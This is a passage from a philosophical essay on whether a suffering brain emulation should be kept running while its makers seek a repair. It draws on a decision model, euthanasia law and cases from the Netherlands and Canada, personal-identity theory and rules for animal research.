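Waiting is also worth little unless somebody learns something in the meantime. Pindyck distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about the cost of a project, using the nuclear power plants of the 1980s as an example. Technical uncertainty is about how hard the project will be, and it resolves only as the work proceeds. The other kind is about the prices of labour and materials, which a company can learn about by waiting because they are set outside the project. Most uncertainty about a repair is technical. If the makers have stopped working on the fault, the emulation gains little by waiting,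 unless other researchers are likely to invent a better method.

A year of agony is irreversible too, so it is misleading to say that only death is. Even if the makers later delete the memory, someone has still been through it. The dam example leaves this out, since a valley does not suffer while the biologists survey it.

### A worked example

A small model shows how these considerations fit together. It leaves out a great deal, but it makes clear which numbers matter.

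| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Current chance that the makers' methods can repair the fault | 0.5 at the start |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the repair arrives, if the fault is repairable | 0.2 |
| V | Worth of the repaired life to the emulation | 40 |
| s | Badness of one subjective year of suffering | 2 |
| k | Subjective years per calendar year | 1 |

Ending the emulation counts as zero, because it brings neither more suffering nor more life. We can think of V as forty good years worth 1 each, so a year of suffering cancels two good years. A rate of 0.2 means a repairable fault takes five years to repair on average, with about an 18% chance of success within the first year. Economists have long modelled research this way, as a discovery with a fixed chance of arriving in each short interval.

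Suppose the emulation considers waiting for another hundredth of a year, or a bit under four days. The chance that the fault is repairable and is repaired in that time is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.001. Multiplying by 40 gives an expected gain of 0.04. The suffering in the same period is 0.01 × 1 × 2, or 0.02. The expected gain is twice the suffering, so waiting is worthwhile.

The length of the period appears on both sides, so it cancels. Waiting a little longer pays as long as

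p × λ × V > k × s

or, if we solve for p, as long as p is greater than (k × s) / (λ × V). With the numbers in the table, this threshold is 2/8, or 0.25.

As in the earlier table of failed repairs, p falls with every year of unsuccessful work. To see how fast, imagine 1,000 emulations in the same position, 500 with repairable faults and 500 with unrepairable ones. After t years, a fraction e^(−0.2t) of the repairable ones are still waiting, along with all 500 of the others. In general, after t years without success,

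p = p₀e^(−λt) / (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀)

where p₀ is the chance at the start. For p to be 0.25, there must be one repairable emulation still waiting for every three unrepairable ones. This happens when the 500 repairable ones have shrunk to about 167, or one third. Setting e^(−0.2t) equal to 1/3 gives t = ln 3 / 0.2, which is about 5.5 years.

The emulation should stop waiting at that point, because p will only keep falling. If an outside development, such as a new way to read the old slices, could raise p again, it may be worth waiting somewhat longer.

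Under this plan, 333 of the 1,000 emulations are repaired within 5.5 years, so the average gain is a third of 40, or 13.3. They suffer for 4.4 years on average, which subtracts 8.8. Waiting for up to 5.5 years is therefore worth about 4.5 more than ending immediately. All of this benefit comes from being able to stop. If the emulation had to choose now between ending immediately and running for fifty years whatever happened, the unrepairable half would suffer the whole time and the average result of running would be −35, much worse than ending now.

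The result depends heavily on how fast the emulation runs:

| k | Threshold for p | Calendar years before stopping | Subjective years before stopping | Chance of repair by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No limit | None | Approaches 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

At twice real time, the threshold equals the chance at the start, so waiting gains nothing even on the first day. At half speed, the emulation gets a better chance of repair for slightly less suffering. This assumes that slowing the emulation does not slow the research. If halving k also halved λ, the threshold would stay at 0.25, and the emulation would experience the same 5.5 years of suffering over eleven calendar years.

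When the emulation is paused, k is zero and waiting does it no harm, so there is never a point at which the wait should end. In *The case for cryonics*, Moen (2015) makes a similar argument about people who have their bodies frozen after death. Since the alternative is certain and irreversible death, even a small chance of revival can make freezing rational. The argument fails if the expected value of the later life is negative, for example because someone who would mistreat the paused emulation might gain control of it. It also leaves open whether anyone may pause an emulation that has asked to be ended.

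We can also use the formula to answer the careful version of the argument from software. Suppose a repair is certain, so that p is 1, but λ is only 0.01, an average wait of a century. If V is 40, then p × λ × V is 0.4, far below the 2 lost to suffering each year. With this V, a certain repair is worth waiting for only if the average wait is less than twenty years.

But an emulation does not age, so V could be much larger. If the repaired life is worth 1,000, the threshold drops to 0.01 and the emulation should suffer for up to 23 years. If V has no limit, the emulation should wait as long as there is any chance of repair, which leads back to Cowley's rule. This is a serious weakness, because nobody knows how long a repaired emulation would live. One reply is to let the emulation set V, since it may reasonably care less about its five-hundredth year than its fifth. Makers who justify a long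 wait by citing thousands of future years should at least have to show that they can keep the emulation running that long.

### Whether the numbers are comparable

Some people will object that a year of agony and a good life can't be measured on a common scale. Philosophers call two things incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equal either. The usual sign is that slightly improving one of them doesn't make it the better one. If someone can't choose between ending the emulation now and waiting for the repaired life, and adding one pleasant afternoon to that life doesn't decide it, then the two options were not exactly equal.

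The formula requires less information than the objection implies, because only the ratio of V to s matters. The emulation only has to say how many years of this suffering it would accept in return for the repaired life, which is twenty in the example. People have answered similar questions. In the 1990s, British researchers asked about 3,000 members of the public to trade length of life against health. On a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0, the worst state on the questionnaire was valued at −0.59. But some of the raw answers were as low as −39, and the researchers rescaled the answers so that none could fall below −1. Most respondents had also never been in the states they were valuing.

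An emulation in agony knows its suffering much better than those respondents did, but it still might only be able to give a range, such as ten to forty years. With the other numbers unchanged, it should then wait somewhere between zero and 9.7 years, so the calculation doesn't help much. But if forecasters put the chance that the fault is repairable at 5%, waiting isn't worthwhile anywhere in the range. The calculation can settle the clearer cases without a precise comparison, and in the others it at least shows what the disagreement is about.

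V belongs in the calculation on the deprivation account of death, which holds that death is bad for someone because it takes away good life they would otherwise have had. Epicurus thought that death is nothing to us, because we no longer exist when it comes. If he was right, V should be left out, because an emulation that ends its life loses nothing. It would then have little reason to suffer for a future it would never miss. Most people find this hard to believe, and it would also imply that a happy person loses nothing by a painless death.

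### Suffering that nothing could make up for

A more radical objection is that no future happiness, however long it lasts, can outweigh extreme suffering. Karl Popper wrote in 1945 that, from the moral point of view, "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure". He was mainly concerned with politics, and with trading one person's pain for another's pleasure. His claim is too strong when applied to a single life, because people sensibly accept the pain of dental treatment or childbirth for what comes after.

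Defenders of the idea therefore usually limit it to the worst suffering. They hold that ordinary pains and pleasures can balance each other, but that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering above some threshold of intensity. Magnus Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) presents several arguments for giving extreme suffering this priority. One reason for this view is that people in the worst pain often say nothing could make it worthwhile, and the rest of us have no comparable experience from which to contradict them.

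If this is correct and the emulation's suffering is above the threshold, it should not be kept running until a repair is found, whatever p and V are. Pausing it would still be acceptable, since it would not suffer while paused. But the repaired life would carry some small risk of extreme suffering, as every life does. A strict version of the view would therefore favour ending the emulation even if the repair were certain to work. For the same reason, it would seem to favour a painless death for everyone else. Most defenders would want to avoid that conclusion, perhaps by ignoring very small risks, but then they have to decide which risks are small enough to ignore.

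Toby Ord and others have objected to the threshold itself. The view implies that a minute of pain just above the threshold is worse than a thousand years of pain just below it, although the two pains feel almost the same. A defender could reply that the threshold is vague, or that pain changes in kind when a person can no longer bear it. The second reply is somewhat plausible, but the comparison between a minute and a thousand years remains odd.

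Others would say that suffering is beyond compensation if the sufferer would not accept any compensation for it. An advantage of this test is that no outsider has to measure intensity. But someone with a kidney stone might refuse every offer at the worst moment and be glad an hour later that nobody took the refusal seriously. An emulation's wish is harder to discount if it has stayed the same for months, in better hours as well as worse ones. If the emulation has also considered the repaired life and would still not accept a year of this suffering to get it, we have little basis for insisting on a finite s.

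The minimum waits in Belgium's and Canada's euthanasia laws apply even to people whose suffering is intolerable. Legislators evidently thought that avoiding mistakes justified some further suffering. They may have been wrong, but anyone who applies these laws to an emulation thereby accepts that other considerations can outweigh unbearable suffering.

### Who may decide that the wait is worthwhile

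Even if the calculation is right, it does not follow that anyone may force the emulation to act on it. Burri's argument is about prudence, or what it is rational to do for your own sake, and we usually let competent adults make imprudent decisions about their own lives.

Dax Cowart's case shows that the two questions can have very different answers. A gas explosion in Texas in 1973 killed his father and left Cowart blind and severely burned. He asked repeatedly to die, but his doctors treated him against his will for over a year, with excruciating baths to clean his wounds. He later became a lawyer, married, and said that he was happy, so V in the model turned out to be large. Yet he maintained for the rest of his life that the doctors had been wrong to force the treatment on him, and he did not think his later happiness had given anyone the right to make him wait for it.

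Davis and Mathison would support him on this. In *The Case for an Autonomy-Centered View of Physician-Assisted Death*, they note that most defenders of assisted death require both an autonomous choice and a benefit to the patient's welfare, and they argue that the autonomous choice is enough. If they are right, the formula can only be advice, and the emulation may ask to be ended even if the forecasters tell it that waiting looks worthwhile.

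A defender of the welfare requirement can reply that the emulation is asking someone else to act. Whoever ends the emulation needs reasons of their own, and may reasonably refuse if a repair is almost certain to come next week. This is close to Miller's point about professional integrity. The reply is fairly convincing for a doctor whose patient can ask another doctor, but less so for makers who caused the fault and control the only computer on which the emulation can run, because they also keep the suffering going.

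A reasonable compromise is for independent forecasters to supply p and λ, and for the emulation to supply the ratio of V to s. We have assumed that the emulation is competent and that its wish to die is settled, so its answer is the best available evidence of how bad its life is, even though it could name a ratio low enough to get the decision it wants. An assessor can check whether it answers consistently on different days and when the questions are worded differently, much as doctors already do with a request to die.

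The calculation is more useful for criticising a refusal than for justifying one. Makers who refuse a request usually claim to do so for the emulation's own good. They need another reason to keep it running if waiting would do it more harm than good, given their own estimates of how likely and how soon a repair is and the emulation's account of its suffering.

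## When the emulation refuses a repair

Once the makers have a repair to offer, the emulation may refuse it because it distrusts them, dislikes what the repair would do to it, or is too worn down to try anything else. Dutch and Canadian law both let competent patients refuse treatment, but they differ on whether someone who has refused can still get help to die.

### The Dutch and Canadian rules

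The Dutch rule comes from the case of a woman the courts called Ms B, who was 50 and physically healthy. Her elder son had killed himself in 1986. When her younger son died of cancer in May 1991, she tried to kill herself the same evening. The psychiatrist Boudewijn Chabot later talked with her for about 24 hours over several weeks. He diagnosed a depressed mood as part of complicated grief and repeatedly tried to persuade her to accept therapy, which would probably have taken a long time and had a small chance of success. She refused. In September she died after taking lethal drugs he gave her.

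In its 1994 ruling on the case, the Dutch Supreme Court accepted that a doctor may sometimes help a patient to die when the suffering has no physical cause. It still convicted Chabot, because none of the seven experts he consulted had examined Ms B, but it imposed no punishment. The court also remarked that suffering is in principle not hopeless if there is "a realistic alternative to relieve the suffering" that the patient has "in complete freedom rejected". It didn't need this remark to decide the case, and it didn't explain what makes an alternative realistic or a refusal completely free.

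A medical disciplinary tribunal was stricter in 1995 and reprimanded Chabot, partly because he could not properly call Ms B untreatable before she had tried treatment. Four of the expert witnesses publicly protested that the tribunal had rejected their opinion without giving reasons.

The RTE still apply a version of the Supreme Court's rule. In the part of their 2026 code on psychiatric disorders, they write that a patient who refuses a reasonable alternative is not suffering without prospect. In their milder general guidance, they write that a competent patient may refuse an intervention, but that the doctor may then be unable to grant the request for euthanasia at that moment. They add in both places that nobody has to try everything, and in the general guidance that sometimes "genoeg is genoeg" (enough is enough).

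In Canada's leading case, *Carter v. Canada* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on assisted death as it applied to competent adults with a grievous and irremediable condition. The judges added that a condition can count as irremediable even if the patient has turned down treatments that are "not acceptable to the individual". They reasoned partly that Canadians could already refuse treatment even if they would die without it, and that a person's response to such a condition is "critical to their dignity and autonomy".

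The judges limited the ruling to circumstances like those before them. Parliament kept the judges' idea in the statute's criterion about acceptable relief, but also required the condition to be incurable. Under the 2023 model standard that Gupta and Downie describe, "incurable" means that no reasonable treatments remain. An emulation's refusal of a repair could therefore be enough under *Carter* but not under the statute.

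In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Mona Gupta also told a parliamentary committee that she and her colleagues wanted access only for people with "a very significant history of disease and treatment". A new emulation would have no such history.

### Refused treatment in 66 Dutch cases

Doctors have applied the Dutch rule fairly flexibly, though it sounds strict. Kim, De Vries and Peteet (2016), in *Euthanasia and Assisted Suicide of Patients With Psychiatric Disorders in the Netherlands*, analysed 66 psychiatric cases from 2011 to 2014, using summaries the review committees had put online. Most patients had been ill for more than ten years, and 39% had received electroconvulsive therapy. Even so, 37 of the 66 (56%) had refused at least one treatment.

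Eighteen of the patients who refused treatment cited a lack of motivation, 12 were worried about side effects or harm, and 10 doubted that the treatment would work. Some gave more than one reason. The treatments they refused ranged from ordinary drugs and psychotherapy to deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. One patient rejected deep brain stimulation after very extensive earlier treatment, and another tried it for a year and stopped.

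Doctors disagreed with one another in 16 cases (24%). In 13 of these, they disagreed about whether further treatment was futile, and in eight about whether the patient was competent. Most of the disagreements were still unresolved when the patient died. The committees nevertheless found fault with only one of the 110 psychiatric cases that doctors reported in those years. In that case, the patient had died three weeks after first meeting the doctor.

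Refusing treatment may still affect whether a patient's request is granted in the Netherlands. All 66 patients in the study had their requests granted, so we can't learn from it how many others doctors turned away for refusing treatment. The survey by Evenblij and colleagues suggests that doctors often refuse requests because of untried alternatives. The summaries often lack the detail needed to judge whether a refused treatment was reasonable, but they do show that "reasonable alternative" leaves a lot of room for judgement and that the committees mostly defer to the doctor.

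### Four things an emulation might refuse

The table gives the likely result under each law if the emulation meets all the other requirements.

| The emulation refuses | Netherlands | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| A tested repair with small side effects | The request fails for now | Enough under *Carter*, but probably not under the statute |
| An untested repair | The request can usually go ahead | The request can usually go ahead |
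| A repair that would alter memory or character | Depends on the size of the change, with a large say for the emulation | The request can probably go ahead |
| Further waiting | Depends on what it would be waiting for | Also depends on this, but the emulation's view of the wait counts for more |

Suppose that a repair takes an hour, leaves a slight numbness in the fingertips, and has worked on nine out of ten other emulations with the same fault. This repair is clearly a reasonable alternative. If the emulation refuses it because of the numbness, a Canadian assessor would have to accept that the emulation finds this side effect unacceptable, but could hardly agree that no reasonable treatment remained.

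The assessor should also ask why the emulation would refuse this repair while in agony. If it says it would want to die even without the pain, for example because it can't bear being a copy, the fault is not its main reason for asking to die, and its case is closer to the completed-life cases. If it says it doesn't believe the makers' figures, an independent modeller can check them.

An untested repair is different because nobody knows whether it would bring substantial relief, which is the first thing a Dutch doctor has to establish. Canada's model standard similarly concerns treatments that are both recognised and potentially effective. Trying an untested repair on a person is also research, and the usual rule in medical research is that competent people may decline for any reason.

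The makers might answer that an emulation has much less to lose from an experiment than a patient does, because they can save its state first and restore it if the attempt goes badly. Saving its state reduces the risk of lasting harm, but not the suffering during a failed attempt.

A series of quick, reversible attempts might be a reasonable alternative even if no single attempt is, so an assessor should judge the series as a whole, including its total burden. Under the Dutch code, past treatments count towards that burden, so an emulation that has been through fifteen failed attempts would have a good case for refusing the next five.

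Refusals are harder to judge when the repair would alter memory or character. Patients who have electroconvulsive therapy often lose some memories from around the time of treatment, and many accept this. Similarly, an emulation would have a fairly weak objection to a cure that required deleting its memories of three bad weeks, but a very strong one if the cure required deleting its memories of its children. That objection doesn't depend on whether the same person would survive the change, because losing those memories would be a serious harm either way.

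The RTE's position on palliative care supports giving the emulation a large say. They write that a patient can have good reasons to refuse palliative treatment, such as wanting to stay alert and conscious, and that the final decision is the patient's. Refusing palliative sedation need not rule out euthanasia. If a patient may refuse relief that would cloud their mind for their last days, an emulation should be allowed to refuse relief that would dull its mind permanently.

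The makers could reply that the fault has already changed the emulation's character and the repair would change it back. This is a good reply if the emulation started last week and the person scanned was cheerful. People who recover from depression often say they feel like themselves again. The reply gets weaker with time. After ten years with the fault, the emulation may have friends, opinions and habits it acquired as the person it is now, and the person in the scan may seem like a stranger to it.

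### Whether waiting is a treatment

An emulation might also say that it refuses to wait any longer for a repair. Waiting doesn't relieve agony, so it isn't a treatment for it. Doctors sometimes prescribe waiting for a slow-growing prostate cancer, monitoring the tumour to spare the patient the side effects of treatment, but this makes sense because the patient feels well in the meantime.

Waiting for a repair is not a medical treatment, but Dutch law does not require an alternative to euthanasia to be medical. Waiting alone would still not count as a reasonable alternative, because any relief would come from the repair. An emulation that refuses to wait is refusing a repair because it would come too late. If the repair has a good record and will be ready in a month, that is much like refusing the repair itself, and the request for euthanasia would probably fail. If nobody knows whether or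 when a repair will come, the makers have not yet offered one that the emulation could refuse.

Under the Canadian statute, a period of agony before the repair is one of the conditions of relief, and the emulation may find it unacceptable. But if the repair is a month away, it would be ready two months before anyone could lawfully end the emulation's life, because the assessment normally takes at least 90 days.

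A more ambitious argument for refusing to wait is that running an emulation is a form of life support. An emulation exists only as long as someone supplies it with computing power, much as some patients live only as long as a machine breathes for them. In 1992 a Quebec court allowed a paralysed woman of 25, known as Nancy B., to have her respirator switched off. She did not have to prove that her suffering was irremediable, because she was refusing treatment. If the comparison holds, an emulation could demand that its makers stop running it, even if its faults might later be repaired.

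I think this argument is partly right. A competent person's demand to have a machine switched off is a strong reason to do it, even if the makers own the machine. But a respirator replaces one failing function, whereas the computer runs all of an emulation's functions, including its thinking, so it is closer to a whole body than to a medical device. Switching it off would also only pause the emulation, because the saved state would remain intact. Ending the emulation permanently would require someone to delete the saved copies, and a right to refuse treatment does not obviously include a right to have them deleted.

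Neither country gives patients a right to have a doctor end their life. The RTE write that doctors may decline even when a request meets every requirement, and the judges in *Carter* said that their declaration would not compel a doctor to take part. So an emulation that calls the wait for a repair a treatment, and refuses it, does not gain a right to be ended.

### Whether the fault causes the refusal

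The makers may object that the fault itself is making the emulation refuse, which could well happen. A fault in the reward circuits could leave it unable to care whether a repair works, and a fault in the fear circuits could make it dread every repair. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the most common reason for refusing treatment was lack of motivation, which is also a symptom of depression. Kim and colleagues add that personality disorders commonly played a role in refusals.

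Assuming that the request to die is competent does not answer this objection. The RTE point out that someone can be competent to make one decision and not another. An emulation might understand very well what it means to be ended and still be unable to think clearly about a repair, perhaps because it is convinced the makers want to torture it.

An emulation's refusal of a repair is not enough to show that it is incompetent. If it were, only patients who agreed with their doctors would count as competent, and the right to refuse treatment would be worthless. In *Chabot*, the Dutch judges rejected the general claim that a psychiatric patient cannot make a voluntary request. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted in *Carter* that doctors can assess capacity person by person, as they already do when patients refuse life-sustaining treatment.

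The RTE check whether a patient who asks to die can communicate intelligibly about the request, understand the relevant medical information, grasp their own situation and the alternatives, and explain why they want euthanasia. An assessor could do the same when an emulation refuses a repair, by asking whether it can say what the repair would do and how often it has worked, and whether it understands that its suffering will probably continue without the repair. An emulation that answers correctly and says it would rather die than lose its love of music has given a reason that other people can understand, even if they would choose differently.

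If a psychiatric disorder is involved, the Dutch code requires the doctor to rule out that it has impaired the patient's judgement. Under the rule from *Chabot*, an emulation's suffering isn't hopeless if it freely refuses a reasonable repair. If the fault causes the refusal, the refusal isn't free, but the same fault may well cast doubt on the emulation's request to die. The request would probably be denied either way.

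A Canadian case shows how hard these judgements can be. Scott Starson, who had bipolar disorder and a serious interest in physics, refused medication because he thought it would dull his mind. An Ontario board found him incapable of deciding about his treatment. In 2003 a majority of the Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the board had let its view of his best interests influence its judgement of his capacity. His health later collapsed, and in 2005 a new board found him incapable and doctors treated him. The majority may still have been right about his capacity in 2003, since competent people also make choices that turn out badly.

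Assessors could reduce the risk of bias by judging the emulation's capacity before they know whether it will accept the repair. Otherwise they are likely to examine a refusal closely but an acceptance hardly at all, although a desperate emulation might agree to anything. They could also compare its reasons with what the original person valued. If that person wrote before the scan that they would never accept a drug that blunted their feelings, and the emulation refuses the repair for the same reason, the fault probably didn't cause the refusal. A mismatch would be much weaker evidence that the fault did cause it, because living in agony can give anyone new reasons.

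### Repair without consent

If the emulation is competent and still refuses, the makers might be tempted to repair it anyway. The repair would take a minute, might not hurt, and would end the suffering they caused.

The law on human patients mostly supports the right to refuse treatment. In *Carter*, the judges wrote that the right to decide about one's own medical care holds even when the decision may lead to death. In one of the cases behind this principle, a doctor gave a blood transfusion to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who carried a card refusing blood. The transfusion may have saved her life, but in 1990 an Ontario court upheld an award of damages against the doctor.

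Psychiatric law sometimes allows treatment that a competent patient refuses. Under the Dutch law on compulsory mental health care, in force since 2020, doctors must respect a competent patient's wishes about care unless the patient's life is in acute danger or other people are at considerable risk of serious harm. An emulation in agony would usually meet neither condition, since its fault isn't killing it and it has no means of killing itself. English law goes further and lets doctors give psychiatric medication to some detained patients who competently refuse it. But even in England, nobody may perform brain surgery for a mental disorder without the patient's consent, and rewriting the connections in an emulation is closer to surgery than to medication.

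The makers might predict that the emulation will thank them afterwards. In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone defended some compulsory treatment on roughly this ground. The argument may have merit for human patients, but it is dangerous here because the makers would be changing the emulation whose gratitude is supposed to justify the repair. With enough control, they could guarantee that gratitude. Dax Cowart's doctors had no such control over him, so he could go on criticising them.

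Repairing a copy would not avoid the problem either. The copy would start with the same memories and the same refusal, so the makers would be overriding the copy's wishes instead of the original's, and the original would still need relief.

If the emulation isn't competent to decide about the repair, someone else may have to. Dutch law lets a representative consent to treatment for an incompetent patient, but nobody can request euthanasia on a patient's behalf. A finding of incompetence would therefore take away the emulation's power to refuse the repair and, in many cases, its power to ask for death. The makers have too much to gain from such a finding to make it themselves, and they should not be the representative either. Before the scan, the original person should choose a representative and write down which changes they would refuse.

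The Dutch rules can leave a competent emulation in a stalemate. If it refuses a reasonable repair, no doctor may end its life, but nobody may impose the repair, so it goes on suffering. This seems acceptable if its only objection is that the repair would numb its fingertips, since it can end the stalemate at any time by changing its mind. It is much less acceptable if the assessors have underestimated how much the repair would take away. The makers should then ask exactly what the emulation objects to and try to remove that from the repair, and the assessors should reconsider whether the repair was ever a reasonable alternative.

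## Who bears the suffering while waiting

When an emulation waits for a repair, those who suffer and those who benefit are not always the same. The instance that asked to be ended suffers for as long as it runs, and so do any copies that the developer (the company or institute that made the emulation) runs to test repairs. If a repair works, the repaired self enjoys the life that follows, and later emulations will not have the fault. The developer keeps its working example and learns how to make better ones. The total benefit might outweigh the suffering, but the wait could still be unfair to those who suffered.

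### How suffering adds up across copies

Suppose the makers have 20 possible repairs and need 30 days of subjective time to test each one. They copy the suffering instance 20 times and try a different repair on each copy. Every copy wakes up in the same agony, remembering that it asked to die. If each copy suffers throughout its test, the total is 20 × 30 = 600 days of suffering, all within a month at normal speed. Running the copies at ten times normal speed for that month would raise the total to 6,000 days, or more than sixteen years.

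The total suffering seems to matter at least somewhat, even though each of the 20 copies lives through only 30 days and nobody suffers for 600. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that we can't add up different people's pains in this way, since no one feels the sum. But if the total didn't matter at all, makers who could learn the same thing from one copy would have no reason to prefer that to using 20, which is hard to believe.

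The makers can often get the same information with much less suffering by testing repairs on one copy at a time. Assume that each repair has an independent 10% chance of working, and that each test causes 30 days of suffering whether or not it succeeds. If the makers test 20 repairs at once, each on a separate copy, the chance that at least one works is 88%. If they test the same 20 repairs one at a time and stop at the first success, the chance is the same, but they need only 8.8 tests on average. The table gives the average days of suffering under each plan.

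| Plan | Test copies | Instance that asked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests at once, original running | 600 | 30 | 630 |
| All tests at once, original paused | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| One test at a time, original running | 264 | 264 | 528 |
| One test at a time, original paused | 264 | 0 | 264 |

If the original keeps running, testing one copy at a time reduces the total suffering a little but puts half of it on one person, the original. If the original is paused, testing one at a time is clearly better, because the extra months harm nobody. Makers who pause the original and still run 20 copies at once do so mainly to finish sooner, for their own benefit.

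The makers can reduce the total further by stopping each copy as soon as its repair has clearly failed. If that usually takes an hour, 19 failures would cause about 19 hours of suffering. They should also do as much testing as possible on parts of the model that are unlikely to feel anything. Sandberg suggested to Live Science that researchers might leave the pain systems out of animal emulations, and the makers could do the same for some tests, such as checking whether a repair corrects a cell type's firing rate. But they eventually have to run a copy that could still feel despair to find out whether a repair has removed it.

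The copies also still exist after the tests. A copy whose repair failed makes the same request as the original and has the same claim to an answer. If a repair worked on one copy, the makers should offer it to the original and all the other copies. There might then be 21 healthy people who remember the same marriage and house, so the makers should not create more copies than they can look after.

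### Whether the repaired self can make up for the suffering

We usually accept pain that brings a greater benefit to the person who feels it, but we are much less willing to force pain on one person to benefit another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes the objection that trade-offs between people ignore the separateness of persons, and lists compensation among the practical questions where identity seems to matter.

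Test copies can't compensate one another. *The Time Relative Account of Interests* discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's Division case, in which surgeons transplant each half of one man's brain into a different body, creating two different people. Parfit concludes that the original man no longer exists, but that his relation to each of the two preserves most of what matters to him in continuing to exist.

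Before it is copied, an emulation has reason to care about each of its 20 copies almost as it cares about its own future. It might sensibly accept 19 bad months in exchange for one cure. After the copying, copy 7 has no such reason to care about copy 12. If copy 12 recovers and the makers end copy 7, copy 7 will have suffered for someone else's benefit.

A single instance that waits and is then repaired is in a better position, but how much better depends on what the repair preserves. The philosopher Jeff McMahan's time-relative interest account offers a way to think about this. On this account, set out in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death* (2015), the misfortune of dying depends mainly on how much good life the individual loses and how strongly it would have been psychologically connected to itself at the times when it would have enjoyed that life. McMahan (2018),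 in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, lists memory, character, desire, belief and intention among these connections, which can be stronger or weaker.

The account barely discounts suffering that is about to happen, because people are closely connected to who they will be tomorrow. In one of McMahan's examples, an animal has a condition that will soon kill it painlessly. A vet could save it, but only by causing a few days of moderate suffering. The animal would then have five years of feeling neither good nor bad, followed by ten very happy years. Since most animals live largely in the present, the account can imply that it is better to let this one die, even though the happiness would be greater than the suffering.

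Human beings have much stronger connections to their future selves, and a good repair would keep them. If the makers change one setting and the emulation wakes up with its memories, opinions and friendships intact, hardly any discount applies. The discount would be large if the repair relied on typical values from other people's brains and left someone with a different character, because the wait would then be more like one person suffering for another.

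In the earlier worked example, the repaired life was worth 40 to the emulation, and waiting made sense for up to 5.5 years. If the repair would preserve only 80% of the psychological connection, that life counts for 32, and the limit falls to about 3.9 years. At 50%, waiting gains nothing even on the first day. Nobody knows how to measure this connection as a percentage, but an emulation could reasonably say that it would hardly recognise the repaired person and has little reason to suffer for them.

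Some repairs would delete the suffering from memory. Suppose an emulation is in agony for three years before its makers go back to the state they saved on the first day, correct the fault and restart it from there. The repaired self has no memory of the agony, but it also has nothing else from those three years, so the person who lived through them gets little out of the repair. An emulation may still prefer to forget those years.

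If happiness comes first and worse suffering comes years later, McMahan's account discounts the suffering, so it can favour saving an animal for a few pleasant days even though weeks of agony will follow. McMahan finds this counterintuitive and tries to fix it by adding the view that future misery counts against creating a life but future happiness does not count in favour. McMahan also concedes that letting the first animal die may seem implausible. The account is also about brains, so a strict reader might not apply it to software.

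The discount also does not justify neglecting the repaired self. McMahan distinguishes interests that will exist whatever we do from interests that exist only if we act in a certain way. If ending the emulation is a real option, the repaired self's interests depend on the choice. But if the makers have already decided to keep the emulation running, it will exist next year, and its suffering then counts in full. In that case, two painful weeks of repair now are better than a few months of worse suffering later. Makers who refuse to end an emulation therefore have a stronger reason to work on repairing it.

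### Whether later gratitude settles the matter

The repaired self may be glad that nobody granted the request, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that refusing was in its interests at the time. McMahan imagines a 60-year-old who would have had a better life if she had gone to a different university. She may still be glad that she went where she did, because she met the people she loves as a result. People become attached to the lives they have, so they can be glad about past events that were against their interests at the time.

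McMahan also argues that an interest in not having died earlier can never be frustrated. If the makers grant the request, no repaired self will exist to resent it. Only the person now in pain is certain to have interests at stake.

The original person might try to settle the matter before the scan by telling the makers to ignore any request the emulation makes during its first ten years. McMahan discusses a similar case from the philosopher John Broome, about a person of 30 who wants to prevent himself from refusing painful treatment at 90, so that he can live to 95. McMahan thinks it can be rational to act against one's later interests in this way. But that may not justify other people in enforcing the instruction against someone who is screaming. The person who signed it had not yet felt the pain, and would never feel it if the emulation alone woke up.

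### What researchers owe to people and to mice

An emulation that stays alive while its makers study its fault is a research subject as well as a patient. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, gives participants the right to withdraw at any time without reprisal and puts their rights and interests ahead of the search for knowledge.

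An ordinary participant who withdraws can go home and get the usual care, but a test copy has nowhere to go and still has the fault. If the makers stop the experiment but leave the copy running, they respect its right to withdraw without helping it. Withdrawal should at least mean that the makers pause the copy immediately if it asks. The right to withdraw does not include a right to be ended, so whether a copy should have that right would remain an open question.

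The original also cannot give consent that binds the copies. It may agree to the tests before it is copied, and each copy will remember agreeing. But participants are allowed to withdraw because people often agree to something and then find it unbearable, and every copy needs its own right to stop for the same reason.

The law goes further for laboratory animals in one respect. Under Article 17 of the European Union's Directive 2010/63, a vet or another competent person decides at the end of a procedure whether to keep the animal alive, and must have it killed if it is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm. The article does not require them to wait in case someone discovers a cure. NC3Rs' *Humane killing* explains that European and British law uses the word "killing" rather than "euthanasia" because laboratory animals are not always killed for their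 own benefit.

The words "likely to remain" leave some room for treatment, so a vet who can cure a mouse's infection within days need not kill it. The duty also applies only once the researchers have finished their observations, so they could postpone it by continuing to observe. Other articles limit this by requiring researchers to replace death as the end-point with earlier, humane end-points as far as possible. They also ban, except under a special safeguard clause, any procedure involving severe suffering that is likely to last and cannot be relieved.

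A mouse in lasting agony would therefore have its suffering ended sooner than a human emulation whose makers are waiting for a discovery. Most people think a mouse loses much less by dying than a human does, and McMahan's account explains why. That is a good reason to be more careful before ending a human emulation, but it doesn't justify letting the emulation suffer more in the meantime.

The makers should at least meet the standards for research on mice. Two of the European Union's rules on animal research would be especially useful. The first bars researchers from giving an animal a drug that stops it from showing pain unless it also has adequate anaesthesia or pain relief. A "repair" that stopped an emulation from complaining but left its pain unchanged would be an equivalent mistake. The second restricts the reuse of an animal that has already been through a severe procedure. Makers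 could get around such a rule by restoring a saved state after each failed attempt and saying that the restored instance had never suffered, so they should count every attempt that an emulation lived through, even if no one remembers it.

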